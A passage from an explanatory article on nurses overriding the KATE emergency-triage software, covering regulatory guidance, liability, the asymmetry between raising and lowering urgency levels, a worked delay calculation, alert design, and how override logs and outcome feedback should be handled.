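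According to the National Law Review, the 2026 revision removed most of the wording that made software for urgent decisions automatically fail the third criterion as well. That makes little difference here, because software that fails any of the four criteria remains a device.

The guidance is not binding, and it concerns products. It doesn't give a nurse the right to override a regulated tool or stop her employer from punishing her for doing so. In the United States, those matters depend largely on employment law, state licensing rules and contracts. The guidance recommends that software intended to qualify for the exemption identify the information it used and anything missing. It would be useful for a triage tool that can't qualify to do the same, because the nurse could then see that nobody had entered the colour of the man's face.

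### Who is liable

In a negligence case over harm to a patient, a court generally asks whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful professional would have in the same circumstances. It does not automatically excuse a clinician for following the tool or fault one for overriding it. According to Scientific American, "the aftermath still belongs to the clinician", even if the alert was hard to explain.

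The legal risk is greater when a nurse lowers a patient's level, though. If she moves the man with the stomach ache up without a reason and he turns out to be well, he has nothing to sue over. Someone who waited longer because of him might, but would struggle to prove that her decision caused the harm. If she moves a patient down and he collapses, the log will contain the tool's more urgent recommendation next to her own. Fear of a lawsuit therefore encourages nurses to raise levels freely and lower them rarely, whatever the hospital's rule.

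It could also discourage nurses from recording their concerns honestly. Suppose a nurse records that she is worried about the man, accepts level 3 anyway, and he dies in the waiting room. A lawyer could use her entry to argue that she knew he was in danger. A nurse who foresees this may record a concern only when she intends to act on it. The hospital then loses the data on dropped concerns, which it needs to judge how wisely nurses override.

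A hospital can promise not to discipline nurses, but it can't promise that a patient won't sue or that a licensing board won't investigate. It can commit to defending any nurse who followed the override rule in good faith and paying the costs. Its policy should also describe an entry of concern accurately, as an uncertain signal that is usually a false alarm.

### Raising a level and lowering one

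A rule can let nurses raise a patient's urgency level freely but make it harder to lower, because undertriage usually does more harm than overtriage. In the Danish ward trial, nurses could subtract points as well as add them, and surgical deaths rose, which is weak evidence for such a rule.

A clinician's sense that a patient is well can also be informative, as it was in Riga, and a department that ignores it will keep some well patients in the urgent queue. Shanahan gave the Worcester Business Journal the example of a patient with a fast heart rate who says hospitals make him anxious. A nurse might reasonably keep him at a less urgent level than KATE recommends. She can state her reason in a few words and test it by taking his pulse again ten minutes later, which matters because a frightened patient may also be bleeding.

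Nurses also change levels for reasons unrelated to illness. Shanahan said that before KATE, some gave sicker patients a less urgent level to get them into an area that saw minor cases quickly. They meant well, but the area filled up with people who needed hours of care. If nurses could upgrade patients freely, they could also assign a more urgent level than the illness warranted to get someone seen sooner.

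An invented example shows what harm the shortcut could do. Doctors start with a new patient every 10 minutes, and moving the man with the stomach ache to level 2 puts him ahead of 12 people they would otherwise see first. They see him 120 minutes sooner, and each of the 12 waits 10 minutes longer. His nurse's concern has raised his chance of critical illness to 4.3%, compared with 1% for each level 3 patient he passes and 10% for each level 2 patient. On a quiet evening all 12 are at level 3, but on a crowded one six of them are at level 2.

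| Average delay to critically ill patients | Quiet evening | Crowded evening |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided, if he is the one who is ill | 4.3% × 120 = 5.2 minutes | 4.3% × 120 = 5.2 minutes |
| Caused, among the 12 he passes | 12 × 1% × 10 = 1.2 minutes | (6 × 10% + 6 × 1%) × 10 = 6.6 minutes |

The same concern about the same man justifies moving him up on the quiet evening but not on the crowded one. In this example, he should pass other patients only if his risk is higher than their average risk. If upgrading is so easy that nurses move six people like him ahead of the six urgent patients, each urgent patient waits an extra hour instead of an extra 10 minutes. If staff start claiming concern to move patients up for other reasons, so that only 2% of those they move up are critically ill, the benefit of each move falls to 2.4 minutes.

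The example treats every minute of delay as equally harmful, which is wrong for a stroke. It also assumes that moving a patient up means taking a doctor's next free slot. A department could instead let any nurse raise a patient's level freely when no urgent patients are waiting, and ask a second, experienced nurse for a quick look when they are. That would delay urgent patients little, if at all. But a crowded department has the fewest nurses to spare, so the rule needs to move the patient up by default if nobody comes within ten minutes.

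### Whether to ask for a reason

A typed reason lets colleagues check the claim and makes it a little harder to move a patient up as a favour. But spending 30 seconds typing a reason adds about a fifth to a 2.38-minute assessment, and the duty nurses in Dong's Canadian study, who rarely overrode their software, were working in a crowded department. A compulsory text box also pushes a nurse who doesn't know what worried her to invent a reason. That would give the hospital false data about what nurses notice, which is worse than leaving the box blank.

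The short list suggested for the override study, which includes "I can't say" as an option, avoids most of this and takes one click. Some nurses will pick "I can't say" because it is quickest, even when they could have named the man's grey face. The list can reduce this by offering common observations, such as skin colour or slow answers, as equally quick choices.

The case for requiring a specific reason is stronger when a nurse lowers a patient's urgency level. There is usually less hurry, and if the nurse acts on a feeling of reassurance they can't explain, the patient may not be reassessed for hours.

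### Concern before the score

A nurse who sees the tool's level first may drop her worry before recording it. KATE avoids this by having the nurse choose a level first and showing an alert only if its own level is different. The alert can also prompt her to correct slips, such as a pulse of 18 entered because she swapped the heart and breathing rates.

However, an alert on every disagreement makes it harder for a nurse to act on concern she can't explain. If KATE recommends level 3 for the man with the stomach ache, she can avoid an alert by agreeing, but if she gives him level 2, she has to deal with one and has no facts to support her choice. A department could log the disagreement without an alert when the nurse's level is the more urgent one. Some needless upgrades would then go uncorrected, including those caused by typing errors, so the department might keep a simple warning for impossible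 values.

Asking the nurse first could also make her resist a justified alert for level 2 once she has chosen level 4. The form can make it easier for her to change her mind by calling her first entry provisional and not requiring a reason when she accepts a more urgent level. Warnings of immediate danger should appear at once, even if she hasn't finished the form.

### Who reads the log

Someone has to review the overrides, or the hospital will not learn whether they help. The nurses' manager knows the staff and can act on a problem, but nurses who expect the log to affect their appraisal will override less often, or only when they are sure they can justify it.

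An individual nurse's record is also too small to judge unexplained concern fairly. Suppose a nurse moves up 20 patients a year because of such concern, and each has a 4.3% chance of being critically ill. There is a 42% chance that none of them is (0.957^20). If the nurse's concern carried no information and each patient had only a 1% chance, the chance of finding none would be 82%. A year without a critically ill patient in this group is therefore weak evidence that a nurse's concern is uninformative. Across 50 nurses and 1,000 such overrides, the expected number of critically ill patients is 43 at the 4.3% rate and 10 at the 1% rate, which a reviewer could easily tell apart.

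A small group that includes triage nurses, a doctor and someone who can analyse the data should look for patterns in the log across the department, without passing names to managers. A hospital must be able to act against a nurse who repeatedly lowers the triage levels of patients from one ethnic group, so the rule should not ban all use of the log in discipline. It can limit discipline to dishonesty, recklessness and persistent disregard of the rule, and exclude honest judgments that turned out badly.

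The group should also count the tool's errors. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false alarms. Staff must evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. His employer, Kaiser Permanente, replied that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously. A log of each alert's outcome and the minutes staff spent on it could settle such a dispute. It could also support a decision to drop a tool. UC Davis Health dropped a wearable sensor after a pilot of about a year in which its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

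### Whether nurses learn the outcomes

Regular lists of their patients' outcomes would give triage nurses the feedback they now lack, but a plain list may discourage them. Even the Belgian doctors' gut feelings produced 22 false alarms for each serious infection they caught. A nurse who reads that 19 of the last 20 patients she worried about went home may decide not to flag the next one.

The hospital can prevent that by printing the department's figures beside hers, along with the number of false alarms it will accept for each sick patient caught. The list should include the patients she worried about but left at the tool's level, because only their outcomes can show her whether she defers to the tool too easily. She should receive it privately and within weeks, while she still remembers the patients.
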